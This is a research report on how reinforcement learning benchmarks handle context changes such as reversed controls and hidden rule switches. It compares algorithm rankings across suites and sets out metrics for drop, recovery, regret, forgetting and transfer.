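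Each game has several levels, and the score combines how many the agent finishes with how few actions it needs. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula. Level l has weight l, and hₗ and aₗ are the numbers of actions that the human baseline and the agent use on it. If the agent finishes the first k of L levels, then

score = min(C, E)

C = (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

E = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + k·eₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + L), where eₗ = min(1.15, (hₗ/aₗ)²)

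In a game with six levels, an agent that matches the human pace on the first four and then gets stuck scores 10/21, or 48%. One that finishes all six but always takes twice as many actions as the human scores only 25%. The human baseline comes from first-time players, who also had to work out the rules, so the score allows for the actions this takes. A slow start lowers the score only slightly. An agent that needs ten times the human's actions on level 1 and then matches the human pace on the rest still scores 95%.

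Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations and stores its notes. The table gives the newest scores, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for September and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) for December.

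| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's own adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which leaves little room for slow starts.

The two columns differ mainly in memory. Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it keeps, while the adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. Preserving the reasoning roughly doubles Gemini 4 Argon's score.

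Systems that write down what they learn do well for a similar reason. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's mechanics as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and plan with it. The models scored about 99% on the 25 public games by July, though weak games were rerun with a second model and the better result kept. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs on an open-source model without internet access and keeps files of confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses. It reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition.

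*DiG-bench* (2026) separates finding the rules from playing well once they are known, which none of these scores does. It runs text games both with the rules supplied and with the rules hidden. CARL allows the same comparison between agents that see the context and agents that don't.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to an abrupt change than the board game does, because new elements appear from level to level. According to *VISTA* (2026), these can be objects, layouts or constraints, but the levels of a game share their underlying mechanics. What an agent has learned therefore generally remains true, and the start of a level clearly signals that something may be new. If a rule reversed in the middle of a level, a file of ruled-out hypotheses could become a handicap, because the agent would have to reopen questions it had marked as settled. A program that predicts the next screen might reveal the change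 at once, because its prediction would fail.

### What the suites leave out

CARL and the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, the two suites in the table below that their designers describe as contextual, keep the context fixed for a whole episode. So do Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels, and Alchemy. None of these four suites tests an abrupt switch.

Only Space Fortress and AbideGym are designed to make a working plan fail in the middle of an episode, and both give a visible sign of the change. NovGrid hides its change but makes it only once, between episodes. No suite in the table combines a hidden context with abrupt changes during an episode, although the hidden-mode MDP describes this problem.

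| Suite | What changes | When | Can the agent see it? | What is scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARL | Mostly physics, such as gravity, mass or length | Between episodes | The experimenter decides | Return across training and test contexts |
| Actuator Inversion Benchmark | Whether motor commands have the opposite effect | Between episodes | Not from the current state alone | Return, rescaled for each environment |
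| Procgen | Level layout and appearance | Between episodes | Yes, on the screen | Return on levels not used in training |
| Alchemy | What each potion does and what stones are worth | Between episodes | Stone values yes, potion effects no | Points, compared with an ideal observer |
| NovGrid | One rule, such as which key opens the door | Once, between two training episodes | No | Drop, speed of recovery and final level |
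| AbideGym | How the door opens, then the size of the grid | Within an episode, if the agent stays idle | Yes, a new tile and a flag | No results published |
| Space Fortress | The right rate of fire | Within an episode, many times | Yes, a bar on the screen | Game points |
| HackAtari | Colours, object behaviour or mazes | Between training and testing | Colours and mazes yes, behaviour only through play | Score lost relative to the original game |
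| AgarCL | The agent's speed, its view and its opponents | Gradually, as cells grow | Partly | Mass gained |
| EBR-bench (*Earthborne Rangers*) | Nothing in the rules | – | The agent has the rulebook | Objectives achieved in the better of the last two playthroughs |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The whole game, then new elements on each level | Between games and between levels | New levels yes, rules no | Levels finished and actions used, relative to first-time human players |

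## Does adding context change alter which algorithm comes out best?

If algorithms ranked in the same order on a suite with context changes as they do on Atari, researchers could keep choosing algorithms by their Atari scores and lose little. A different order would support Agarwal, Hope and Sycara only if the context changes caused it, because rankings also change when researchers pick other games, tune the algorithms differently or use another version of the same task.

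### How far rankings move without any context change

Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on several subsets of the Atari games, with five training runs per game, and summarised each subset with an interquartile mean. Which algorithm scored higher depended on the subset, even though Rainbow is an improved version of DQN and the games never changed. Researchers who can't run the full suite can reduce this problem by using the subsets of 5 and 10 games that Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter selected statistically in 2023 to preserve the full suite's ranking of algorithms.

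Hyperparameter settings can matter as much as the choice of games. In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) varied 12 hyperparameters of two agents on the 26 games of the 100k benchmark. The agents were the retuned Rainbow of van Hasselt and colleagues and a variant of DQN adapted to the same benchmark. They trained every configuration five times for 100,000 decisions, then repeated this with fewer hyperparameter values for 10 million decisions. This took about 108,000 training runs in total.

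Hyperparameters that worked well for one agent mostly worked well for the other, but they mostly stopped working well when training lasted longer, and they transferred worst between games. In some cases, batch sizes ranked in the opposite order in Kangaroo and Gopher. Even the ranking of values for a small constant in the Adam optimiser, which prevents division by numbers close to zero, changed between the short and long runs.

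To measure this, Obando-Ceron and colleagues ranked the values of each hyperparameter in each situation. For each value, they divided the gap between its best and worst rank by the number of values minus one, then averaged the results. Suppose three batch sizes rank 1, 2, 3 in one game and 3, 2, 1 in another. The gaps are 2, 0 and 2, which become 1, 0 and 1 after division, so the score is 0.67. If the ranks had stayed the same, the score would be 0.

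Castro cites this study as evidence that the ranking of algorithms depends on the length of training. The study ranks settings of a single agent, but its result matters for algorithms too, because researchers often give one algorithm settings that suit the test and leave its rival with settings made for a different test. Rainbow was the rival in the first comparison with SimPLe.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, September 2026), a much larger study, directly supports the same point about algorithms. It compared ten offline algorithms, which learn from recorded play without playing themselves, on 114 datasets, 57 of them from discrete-action games. Most algorithms were used to train about 200 policies per dataset. The strongest algorithms did similarly well on average, but the best one differed a good deal from one environment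 to the next.

Tuning also changed the order. On 49 datasets, Omi and colleagues compared their tuned agents with the original implementations, run with their designers' recommended settings or the closest available ones. Two of the algorithms, IQL and BCQ, try to avoid actions that the recordings don't cover. BCQ did better than IQL with the original settings but worse after tuning, on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap. Different selections of datasets, each as large as an established test suite, could also give conflicting rankings.

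The clearest reversal involves the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. Two widely used software suites, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, each have a version of it. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) trained SAC, which learns without a model of its environment, and two methods that learn one, MBPO and ALM, using 30 seeds, far more than most studies. On the Gym version, the model-based methods matched or beat SAC. On the DeepMind version, SAC struggled but earned some reward, while both model-based methods earned none.

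The Gym and DeepMind versions of Hopper differ in ways that seem minor. The DeepMind robot has an extra joint, and its reward always lies between 0 and 1. Its episodes also continue after a fall, so the robot can lie on the ground earning nothing, whereas Gym ends the episode. To test whether this last difference was responsible, Voelcker and colleagues removed the early ending from the Gym version. MBPO then did badly, but ALM and SAC did about as well as before, so the difference explains MBPO's failure but not ALM's. A newer model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, does well on the DeepMind Hopper, so learning a model isn't the problem in itself.

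The order of the algorithms reversed in these experiments even though each agent trained and was tested on the same version and never faced a change. So a researcher who adds context changes to a suite and finds that a different algorithm comes out best has to rule out many ordinary causes before attributing the result to those changes.

### PPO and Rainbow on generated levels

Procgen builds a new level for each episode, so it might be a suitable test. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained PPO and Rainbow on all 16 of its games, with three seeds each. PPO performed much more consistently across the suite, but Rainbow did significantly better in several games. If Rainbow is stronger than PPO on Atari, as its reputation suggests, varied levels seem to have reversed the ranking.

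The published evidence doesn't establish that adding context change alters which algorithm comes out best. Cobbe and colleagues ran their PPO on Atari and describe its results as competitive, but they did not run Rainbow there. They show both sets of results as learning curves without a table of scores, and their Atari runs left out sticky actions. The paper therefore has no matched rankings to compare.

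Tuning is a second problem. With its usual settings, Rainbow hardly learned anything on Procgen. The team suspected that such varied levels made its learning steps too noisy, and improved it greatly by averaging the steps over eight parallel copies. The two algorithms still used different discount factors, 0.999 for PPO and 0.99 for Rainbow, so PPO weighted a reward 300 steps away at 74% of its full value and Rainbow weighted it at 5%. The team reports searching over learning rates for Rainbow but does not mention trying other discount factors, and could not explain why Rainbow remained unstable in some games.

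Even a confirmed reversal would be weak evidence of how well an algorithm recognizes context. The screen shows the level, and what works in one level mostly works in the next. Cobbe and colleagues designed the default games to need little or no memory, and agents with and without it did about equally well. If noisy learning steps held Rainbow back, varied levels would have changed the ranking by making learning unstable, and Rainbow might still have been able to tell situations apart.

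Later Procgen scores show that an overall average can be a poor guide to how algorithms rank in any one game. The next table gives selected results from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the paper on Dreamer. Dreamer is an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. PPG is a later algorithm related to PPO. All agents trained for 50 million steps.

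| Game | PPO, original implementation | PPO, second implementation | PPG | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 10.9 | 12.7 | 31.3 | 8.6 |
| Heist | 2.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Plunder | 11.2 | 4.0 | 13.4 | 23.8 |
| Chaser | 4.5 | 3.5 | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| Normalised mean, all 16 games | 41.2 | 42.8 | 64.9 | 66.0 |

Dreamer's mean score is about one point higher than PPG's, but it wins nine games and loses seven, often by a wide margin. The two implementations of PPO have nearly the same mean score, and each wins eight of the 16 games. In Plunder, the original implementation scored almost three times as much as the second, so the difference between two versions of the same algorithm can be larger than many published differences between algorithms.

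Chaser is the only game in the table with an obvious switch inside the episode. Cobbe and colleagues modelled it on Ms. Pac-Man, with stars that make the enemies vulnerable for a short time. PPG does clearly better than Dreamer on Chaser, although Dreamer does better overall, but the maze, the speed of the game and the reward could each explain that result just as well as the switch.

### A suite built around opposite contexts

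The Actuator Inversion Benchmark allows a much cleaner comparison, because Benad and colleagues test the same methods on tasks where one policy should work in every context and on tasks where it can't. The results cover 14 simulated control tasks, each with two context values that the software sets at the start of an episode and then keeps fixed.

Five of the tasks have overlapping contexts, such as gravity, friction or the strength of the motors. The other nine have non-overlapping ones:

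- In five tasks, one of the context values reverses every motor command. The tasks are pushing a point to a target, balancing a pole, running, and two versions of reaching with a two-jointed arm.
- In three tasks, a context value swaps two controls, so that a command meant for the shoulder moves the wrist.
- In the last, the agent must keep a number x near zero. Its action a changes x at the rate c₁a + c₂a². When x is too high, a small action has to be negative if c₁ is positive and positive if c₁ is negative.

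Benad and colleagues call the last task only weakly non-overlapping because c₁ and c₂ vary continuously and the non-overlapping label is based partly on the poor results of context-blind agents in earlier work.

Each method trained on 20 contexts at once and was then tested, without further learning, on those 20, on 20 new ones from the same ranges, and on 20 from outside them. In the pole task, for instance, training used poles between 0.3 and 0.85 long, and the hardest test used poles up to 2.0 long. Each method had ten training runs per task.

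The eight methods differ mainly in how they get information about the context. All but Amago use SAC with the same standard settings. Each score in the table is an average over all three groups of contexts, with each task's return rescaled so that 1 is about the best possible.

| Method | How it learns about the context | Overlapping | Non-overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concat | Receives the context values with each observation | 0.71 | 0.74 |
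| Decision Adapter | Receives them, and a second network turns them into part of the policy's weights | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Domain randomisation | Not at all, and has no memory | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Amago | Remembers the episode through a recurrent network | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| DMA | Condenses recent steps into a few numbers that help predict the next state | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DMA-Pearl | Does the same, but with numbers held close to a single bell curve | 0.76 | 0.73 |
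| DMA\* | DMA with changes that make those numbers more stable | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| DMA\*-SH | DMA\* with a second network that turns the numbers into weights | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Domain randomisation scores 0.71 where contexts overlap, the same as Concat, which is given the context, but only 0.41 against Concat's 0.74 where they don't. The other seven methods' scores differ by at most 0.04 between the columns. The columns contain different tasks, so a rise of 0.04 doesn't mean that the reversals were easier for that method. Only the gaps between methods in the same column can be compared.

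A comparison of two nearly identical tasks avoids that complication. In both, the agent pushes a point mass to a target, and the mass varies. One task also varies friction, while the other can reverse the force. On new contexts from the training ranges, domain randomisation scored 72 out of 100 and Concat scored 71 in the friction task. In the reversal task, domain randomisation scored 17 and Concat scored 75.

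### Why domain randomisation fails, and why Amago does not

Benad and colleagues give a short proof that explains the collapse. Take any policy π without memory, and let −π be the policy that does the opposite at every step. Playing π with reversed motors produces the same movements as playing −π with normal ones. If J is the expected return with normal motors, the average return of π over the two contexts is

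½[J(π) + J(−π)]

When a policy makes progress towards the target, its opposite usually moves away from it, so the two returns can't both be high. If their sum never exceeds 2Δ, no memoryless policy can average more than Δ. The toy game at the start of this report, where every fixed action averages 0, is the extreme case.

The proof doesn't apply to an agent with memory, which can push once and see which way the point moves. Like the domain randomisation agent, Amago never receives the context values, yet it scores 0.73 on the non-overlapping tasks, almost as much as Concat. So domain randomisation failed because its agent couldn't work out the context, and an agent that can do so doesn't need to be told it. Amago has many more parameters than the SAC agents, which might account for some of its score, but the proof would still apply to a bigger network without memory.

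### Do the two columns rank the methods differently?

A rank correlation gives a rough answer. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), which uses the ALE as its example of ranking agents over many tasks, measures how far apart two rankings are by counting the pairs of agents that they put in opposite orders. Kendall's tau turns the same count into a number from −1, for rankings that are exact opposites, to 1, for identical ones. Scores rounded to two decimals often tie, so the version that allows for ties is the right one here. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, gives it in this form:

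τ = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

N is the number of pairs, C is the number in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second rankings, respectively.

Eight methods make N = 28 pairs. For example, Decision Adapter beats Concat in both columns, so that pair adds one to C. DMA-Pearl beats Concat on overlapping tasks (0.76 to 0.71) and loses on the others (0.73 to 0.74), so that pair adds one to D. Going through all of them gives C = 18 and D = 4. Five pairs tie in the first column and one other pair ties in the second. Therefore

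τ = (18 − 4) / √(23 × 27) = 14 / 24.9 ≈ 0.56

The four reversed pairs are weak evidence that non-overlapping contexts change the ranking much, even though the agreement looks only moderate. In each pair, the two methods are within 0.02 of each other in at least one column, which is less than the uncertainty in most of the scores. Benad and colleagues treat Decision Adapter, Amago and DMA-Pearl as statistically indistinguishable from the best on the overlapping tasks. Obando-Ceron and colleagues decided against Kendall's tau partly because it can give misleading values when the things being ranked perform about equally well.

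Tau also doesn't reflect the most important result in the table, the collapse of domain randomisation. That method was already tied for last place on the overlapping tasks, so its collapse leaves it in last place and reverses no pairs. Because tau counts a loss by 0.01 the same as a loss by 0.33, including the one method that context change clearly hurt makes the rankings look more alike. Without it, tau for the remaining seven methods falls to about 0.47.

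Repeating the calculation for the 20 contexts outside the training ranges gives a tau of about 0.72. All three reversed pairs include DMA-Pearl, which has the highest score on the overlapping tasks, 0.60, but ranks fourth on the others. Benad and colleagues expected it to have trouble, because keeping its context numbers close to one bell curve favours gradual transitions between contexts, while a motor is either reversed or not. So an agent that infers the context can still rank lower because its method suits a different kind of context. The differences are small, though, and nobody has repeated the comparison with a second group of tasks.

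### How much depends on the winning method

DMA\*-SH, which has the highest score in the non-overlapping column, is Benad and colleagues' own method, and they designed the benchmark around a difficulty it was meant to solve. They chose the method's form of normalisation and how much of its input to hide during training by comparing versions on six of the suite's tasks, but deliberately left SAC's settings unchanged for all methods. They did some tuning for its rivals, trying several values of DMA-Pearl's main setting and two kinds of memory for Amago.

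DMA\*-SH has only a modest lead. On the non-overlapping tasks it scored 0.80, against 0.77 for Decision Adapter. On overlapping tasks outside the training ranges it scored 0.59, slightly behind DMA-Pearl at 0.60. A group with no stake in the result should rerun the comparison with equal tuning before anyone concludes that DMA\*-SH is best. The finding that domain randomisation collapses is much safer, because the effect is large, is backed by a proof, and doesn't depend on which of the other methods wins.

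The suite's averages also hide tasks on which domain randomisation, a context-blind method, did very well. On the simulated walker, in new contexts from the training ranges, it came third of the eight methods, with 909 points to DMA\*-SH's 918. On the point mass with reversed force, it came last by a wide margin. A researcher who had tested only walkers with varying gravity and motor strength would reasonably have recommended domain randomisation, the simplest of the eight methods.

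### The Space Fortress and HackAtari orders

In Space Fortress, PPO beat A2C and A2C beat Rainbow in both versions of the game under all three reward schemes. But the comparison covered only three algorithms, and the number of runs wasn't reported. The order was also the same under the default rewards, when no agent ever destroyed a fortress, so none had responded to the context. In HackAtari, PPO outscored IMPALA in ordinary Pong and Breakout, but IMPALA outscored PPO when the Pong opponent froze or the Breakout paddle and ball turned red. That comparison covered six algorithms that learn from pixels and several object-based agents, with 30 test episodes per configuration.

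The ranking of the two algorithms does change in the HackAtari result, but context may not be the reason. The algorithms may have used different networks, and an agent that cannot recognise a context could still come out on top in such a test.

### Reordering or exposure?

On this evidence, adding context change mainly hurts algorithms that cannot use the context, and there is little sign that it reorders the rest. The Actuator Inversion Benchmark is the only comparison here that tests the same methods with both overlapping and non-overlapping contexts. One of its eight methods collapsed, one perhaps slipped a few places, and the others stayed about where they were. The order of three algorithms changed more than that between two versions of the Hopper task, without any change of context.

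This narrower conclusion still matters to people who choose algorithms by their Atari scores. According to Cobbe and colleagues, playing Atari games optimally doesn't generally require memory beyond a few stacked frames. Atari scores therefore don't reward longer memory, and an agent without it can rank first. The usual DQN and Rainbow agents lack longer memory and receive only four images, which show how things are moving but not which buttons the agent pressed, so they could barely detect a reversed joystick. On tasks with latent, non-overlapping contexts, they would probably perform much as domain randomisation did, however high they ranked on Atari.

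Whether a different algorithm comes out best depends on which ones are compared. If the leaders on Atari all lack memory and a mediocre algorithm has it, the mediocre one should come first when the context is hidden. If every algorithm has memory, the ranking may stay much the same. When the context is visible on the screen, as in Ms. Pac-Man or Space Fortress, every agent has the information it needs to recognise it, so differences in performance probably come more from exploration, rewards and the network than from access to the context.

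All of this concerns contexts that stay the same for a whole episode. In the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, the DMA methods infer the context from a window of up to 128 recent steps, all from the same context. If the motors reversed halfway through an episode, the window would include steps from the old context for up to 128 more steps, and the agent might push the wrong way. Amago's recurrent memory could adapt faster or slower than this. An agent with a short window would lose some accuracy while the context is stable but recover sooner after a switch. Changes within an episode seem most likely to reorder capable agents, and they are the kind of change that the complaint about Atari concerned, but no published ranking covers them.

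## What should an evaluation suite contain, and how should it be scored?

A test of context change should vary one thing at a time. In Space Fortress, the reward scheme that made the context easier to identify also increased the reward for responding to it, so we can't tell which of the two helped PPO.

### What to vary

A context change has at least six properties that could each explain why an agent copes or fails.

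| Property | Settings to compare | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A change between episodes, once within an episode, or repeatedly | Whether the agent can drop a plan it has started |
| Warning | No signal, a signal that something changed, or the new rule itself | Noticing a change, as opposed to acting on it |
| Recurrence | The old context never returns, or returns after a short or long gap | Remembering, as opposed to learning again |
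| Overlap | The best context-blind policy loses almost nothing, or almost everything | Whether the agent needs to adapt at all |
| What changes | The effect of an action, or the reward for it | Which evidence the agent can learn from |
| Time to respond | The old behaviour costs a few points, or ends the game within a few steps | Speed of adaptation |

The timing of context changes is easy to get wrong. If the context changes exactly every 200 steps, an agent can count steps and switch without looking at anything else, much as a Space Fortress player could repeat a fixed rhythm. If the context instead changes with probability 1/200 at every step, it still lasts 200 steps on average, but elapsed time doesn't help predict the next change. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of changing environments in which a "scheduler" determines when a parameter such as gravity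 changes and a separate "update function" determines how.

NS-Gym also lets the experimenter warn the agent with a flag that something has changed, the flag plus the size of the change, or a current model of the environment to plan with. In one experiment, the mass of the pole in CartPole kept changing. Monte Carlo tree search, which picks actions by simulating possible futures, averaged 703 points with a warning and 149 without. Double DQN, which relies on what it learned before the test, averaged 101 with a warning and 96 without. AlphaZero, which combines search with a trained network, did worse with a warning, scoring 204 compared with 251 without. A warning helps little if an algorithm cannot use it, so a suite should report the gain from a warning separately for each algorithm.

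An agent can usually detect a change in dynamics sooner than a change in reward. If the joystick reverses, the first push moves the ship the wrong way, but if eating fruit now loses points instead of earning them, the agent can't tell until it eats some. The two changes also call for different corrections. According to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a reward switch forces the agent to reinterpret its feedback, while remapped controls change the meaning of its past behaviour.

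Some evidence suggests that recurrence matters. In the *Continual World* (2021) benchmark, a simulated robot arm learns ten tasks in a row and then repeats the same sequence. Agents did worse the second time, although they had already learned every task. This may be partly because each task, even a repeated one, got a new output layer. A sequence without repeats would not have revealed the drop in performance.

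Varying one property at a time requires a default for all the others. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) provides toy tasks with independent settings for reward delay, noise, irrelevant features and other difficulties, each off by default. With six properties and two settings each, varying one at a time needs 7 tasks (a base version and six variations), while testing every combination needs 64.

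Varying one property at a time requires fewer versions, but it can mislead because some properties interact. If one policy works in both contexts, a warning of the change is useless, so a designer who started from such overlapping contexts would wrongly conclude that warnings don't matter. The base version should therefore be the hard case, with a hidden change at a random step within the episode between contexts that need different policies. Every other version can then differ from it in one respect.

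### Controls that make a failure interpretable

If an agent fails the base version, the change may not be the cause. The most useful control is a matched game that lacks the change but rewards equal effort equally often. MDP Playground defines reward density as the fraction of possible state sequences that earn a reward. With six non-terminal states and sequences of three different states, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 sequences, so a density of 0.25 means that 30 of them earn a reward.

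Nobody can count sequences like this in a video game, but a designer can match the time and number of actions each reward takes. A matched version of Space Fortress could let the twelfth slow hit destroy the fortress. Under the timing assumed earlier, each fortress would take 96 steps instead of 92, so a perfect player could destroy 56 in a game instead of 58. If an agent did well in this version and badly in the original, the change of rhythm would almost certainly be the cause.

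Another control should add the context to the agent's observation and leave the rewards unchanged. If the agent fails when the context is hidden but succeeds when it is provided, it had trouble inferring the context. If it fails in both cases, it had trouble learning what to do.

Agents that adapt through notes or a long history, with fixed weights, also need a test of sensitivity to stale evidence, because everything they have recorded may be wrong after a change. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* recommends such tests. A simple one would be to clear the agent's history at the moment of the change in half of the runs. If clearing improves performance, the agent was relying on old evidence for too long.

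Testing an agent in contexts it never met in training shows whether it learned a rule or a list of cases. Benjamins and colleagues distinguish several ways that test contexts can relate to training contexts. For example, a friction level may fall between two familiar ones, or a goal may be further away than any in training. When the context changes within an episode, the designer should also reserve some change times and some orders of contexts for testing. Otherwise an agent could learn that context B always follows context A and never look for evidence of B.

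The designer also needs separate sets for tuning and testing. Castro recommends this for games, and a suite with context changes should also have separate contexts and change times for each. Separate sets don't solve the problem of settings that someone chose by watching the whole run.

A comparison between people and agents is fair only if both have the same information. In the Space Fortress study, the human players knew the rules in advance and the agents did not. An evaluation could tell one group of people about the possible change beforehand and not tell another, to match the agents that see the context and those that don't. Both groups should face the change under the same conditions as the agents, including whether they can learn from their mistakes during the test.

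### One learning curve, five measures

An invented example shows what the measures capture. An agent learns a game in three phases of 500 episodes each. The context is A in phase 1, B in phase 2 and A again in phase 3, and the agent gets no warning of the changes. Each score is a fraction of what a specialist, an agent trained on one context alone until it stopped improving, earns in the same context. The table gives average scores over blocks of 100 episodes. The last row shows the scores of a fresh agent that learns only B.

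| Phase | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, context A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2, context B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3, context A again | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fresh agent, context B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

After each phase, the experimenter also tests a frozen copy of the agent in both contexts.

| Frozen copy | Score in A | Score in B |
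|---|---|---|
| After phase 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| After phase 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| After phase 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Someone who looks only at the last block of each phase sees 0.8 three times and concludes that the changes did no harm. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) reports that leading methods forgot a great deal whenever a new task began and then recovered, which researchers had missed because they tested only at the end of each task. The paper recommends testing after every update and also reporting the lowest score.

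**The drop** compares scores on either side of the change:

drop = p(last block before) − p(first block after) = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7

Here p is the agent's score as a fraction of the specialist's. This division matters because B may be a harder context in which every agent scores lower. The drop of 0.8 comes from the frozen copy, because the learning agent had already begun to improve during the first block.

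**Steps to recovery** is the time until the score returns to a chosen share of its earlier level. With a share of 90%, the target is 0.72. The agent reaches it in the fifth block of phase 2, so recovery takes up to 500 episodes. With a share of 85%, the target is 0.68 and recovery takes up to 400. The designer should fix the share before seeing any results.

**Regret** adds up the reward lost along the way, compared with an agent that always knows the context and plays it well. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) gives the formula for bandits, which are problems where the agent repeatedly chooses among options and nothing else changes the situation:

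R = E[ Σₜ (maxᵢ μᵢ,ₜ − μ_{Aₜ,ₜ}) ]

Here μᵢ,ₜ is the average reward of option i at time t, and Aₜ is the option the agent chose. In the example, the specialist's score of 1 takes the place of the maximum, so the regret in phase 2 is

100 × (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 250

This equals the reward a specialist earns in 250 episodes. The regret is 200 in phase 1 and 150 in phase 3. Much of the regret comes from learning the game and would have occurred without any change. The fresh agent has a regret of 210 on B, so only 40 of the 250 come from having learned A first.

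If regret is discounted by 0.99 per step from the start of the run, a change at step 500 barely counts, because 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is less than 1%. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) therefore restarts the discounting at the change, which gives equal weight to performance before and after it.

The best policy in the new context is also usually unknown. Benjamins and colleagues use specialists in its place, but warn that a specialist may itself fall short of the best, which would make the agent look better than it is. Keplinger and colleagues propose measuring how much worse a group of previously successful policies perform in the changed environment, but this doesn't separate the harm caused by the change from any increase in difficulty.

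When the context is hidden, even a perfect learner has some regret, as in the sign-flip game. A suite should therefore report the score of the best possible player who can't see the hidden context, as Alchemy does with its ideal observer.

**Forgetting** compares an old context before and after learning a new one:

forgetting of A = p_A(after phase 1) − p_A(after phase 2) = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5

The standard version uses the score at the end of the whole run instead. For A, that gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, because the agent has relearned A by then. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026), which studies recurring tasks, makes the same objection to an end-of-run measure of transfer, and finds that "forward" and "backward" transfer become unclear once tasks repeat. According to *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some benchmarks compare with the best score so far, others with an intermediate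 checkpoint, and some round negative values up to zero. Two papers can therefore use "forgetting" for different quantities.

**Transfer** asks whether earlier learning helped or hurt. Continual World compares the average height of two learning curves, one from the agent and one from a fresh agent on the same task:

transfer = (agent's average − fresh agent's average) / (1 − fresh agent's average)

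On B, this is (0.50 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ −0.19, so having learned A slowed the agent down. For the return to A, with phase 1 as the reference, the same formula gives (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25. The agent had forgotten how to play A well, but relearned it faster than it had first learned it. A single score for "handling change" would average these two results into a meaningless number.

Training a fresh agent effectively doubles the computing, so *CORA* (2021), a continual learning benchmark, avoids it. *CORA* instead measures how much better than random play the agent does on a task before training on it. If random play scores 0.1 in B, the example gives 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. This negative score shows that the old habits were harmful at the moment of the change, but not whether they slowed learning afterwards.

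### A total failure that fills 5% of play

Suppose that A takes up 95% of play and B the other 5%. One agent matches the specialist in A but scores zero in B, while another scores 0.94 in both.

| | Score in A | Score in B | Average over play | Average over contexts | Worst context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that fails in B | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Agent that copes with both | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

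Under the usual average, the agent that fails in B ranks first. An agent can also fully offset this failure by scoring 5.3% above the specialist in A (0.95 × 1.053 ≈ 1), a small margin on Atari, where scores have no upper limit and the reference is a human player.

Reporting each context separately solves the problem only if the test contains enough of B. If B applies to whole episodes, 100 test episodes will include about five in B. An agent that succeeds in B half the time would fail all five about once in 32 tests, and one that fails 20% of the time would often succeed in all five. The experimenter can instead start 100 test episodes in each context, then calculate the ordinary average as 0.95 times the score in A plus 0.05 times the score in B. If the context changes within an episode, the experimenter can start many tests shortly before a switch.

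### Extending the ALE or replacing it

Castro proposes that benchmarks should be well understood, diverse, free of experimenter bias and naturally extendable. Reviewers can judge a result on a familiar video game more easily than one on steering a stratospheric balloon. The ALE has around 60 games that differ in difficulty, reward sparsity and appearance. Researchers have extended it with partly hidden screens, multiple players and continuous joystick control.

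Castro's point about bias applies most directly to benchmarks for context change. A new benchmark built to test one capability may be shaped to confirm a researcher's hypothesis, which the Atari games were not. For example, the group that created the Actuator Inversion Benchmark also developed the method that scored highest on its hardest tasks. To reduce this risk, *The Cell Must Go On* keeps minor rules of Agar.io, such as a limit of 14 cells per player, because nobody designed that game for AI research.

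Using commercial games reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Psychologists created Space Fortress, but Agarwal, Hope and Sycara picked it because it contained the switch they were interested in, and then wrote their own reward schemes. Commercial games probably also have their own bias. Players tend to find unannounced rule reversals unfair, so game designers have good reason to signal them, as Ms. Pac-Man does by changing the ghosts' colour. If so, no selection of existing games will contain many hidden contexts, and whoever builds the suite will have to add them.

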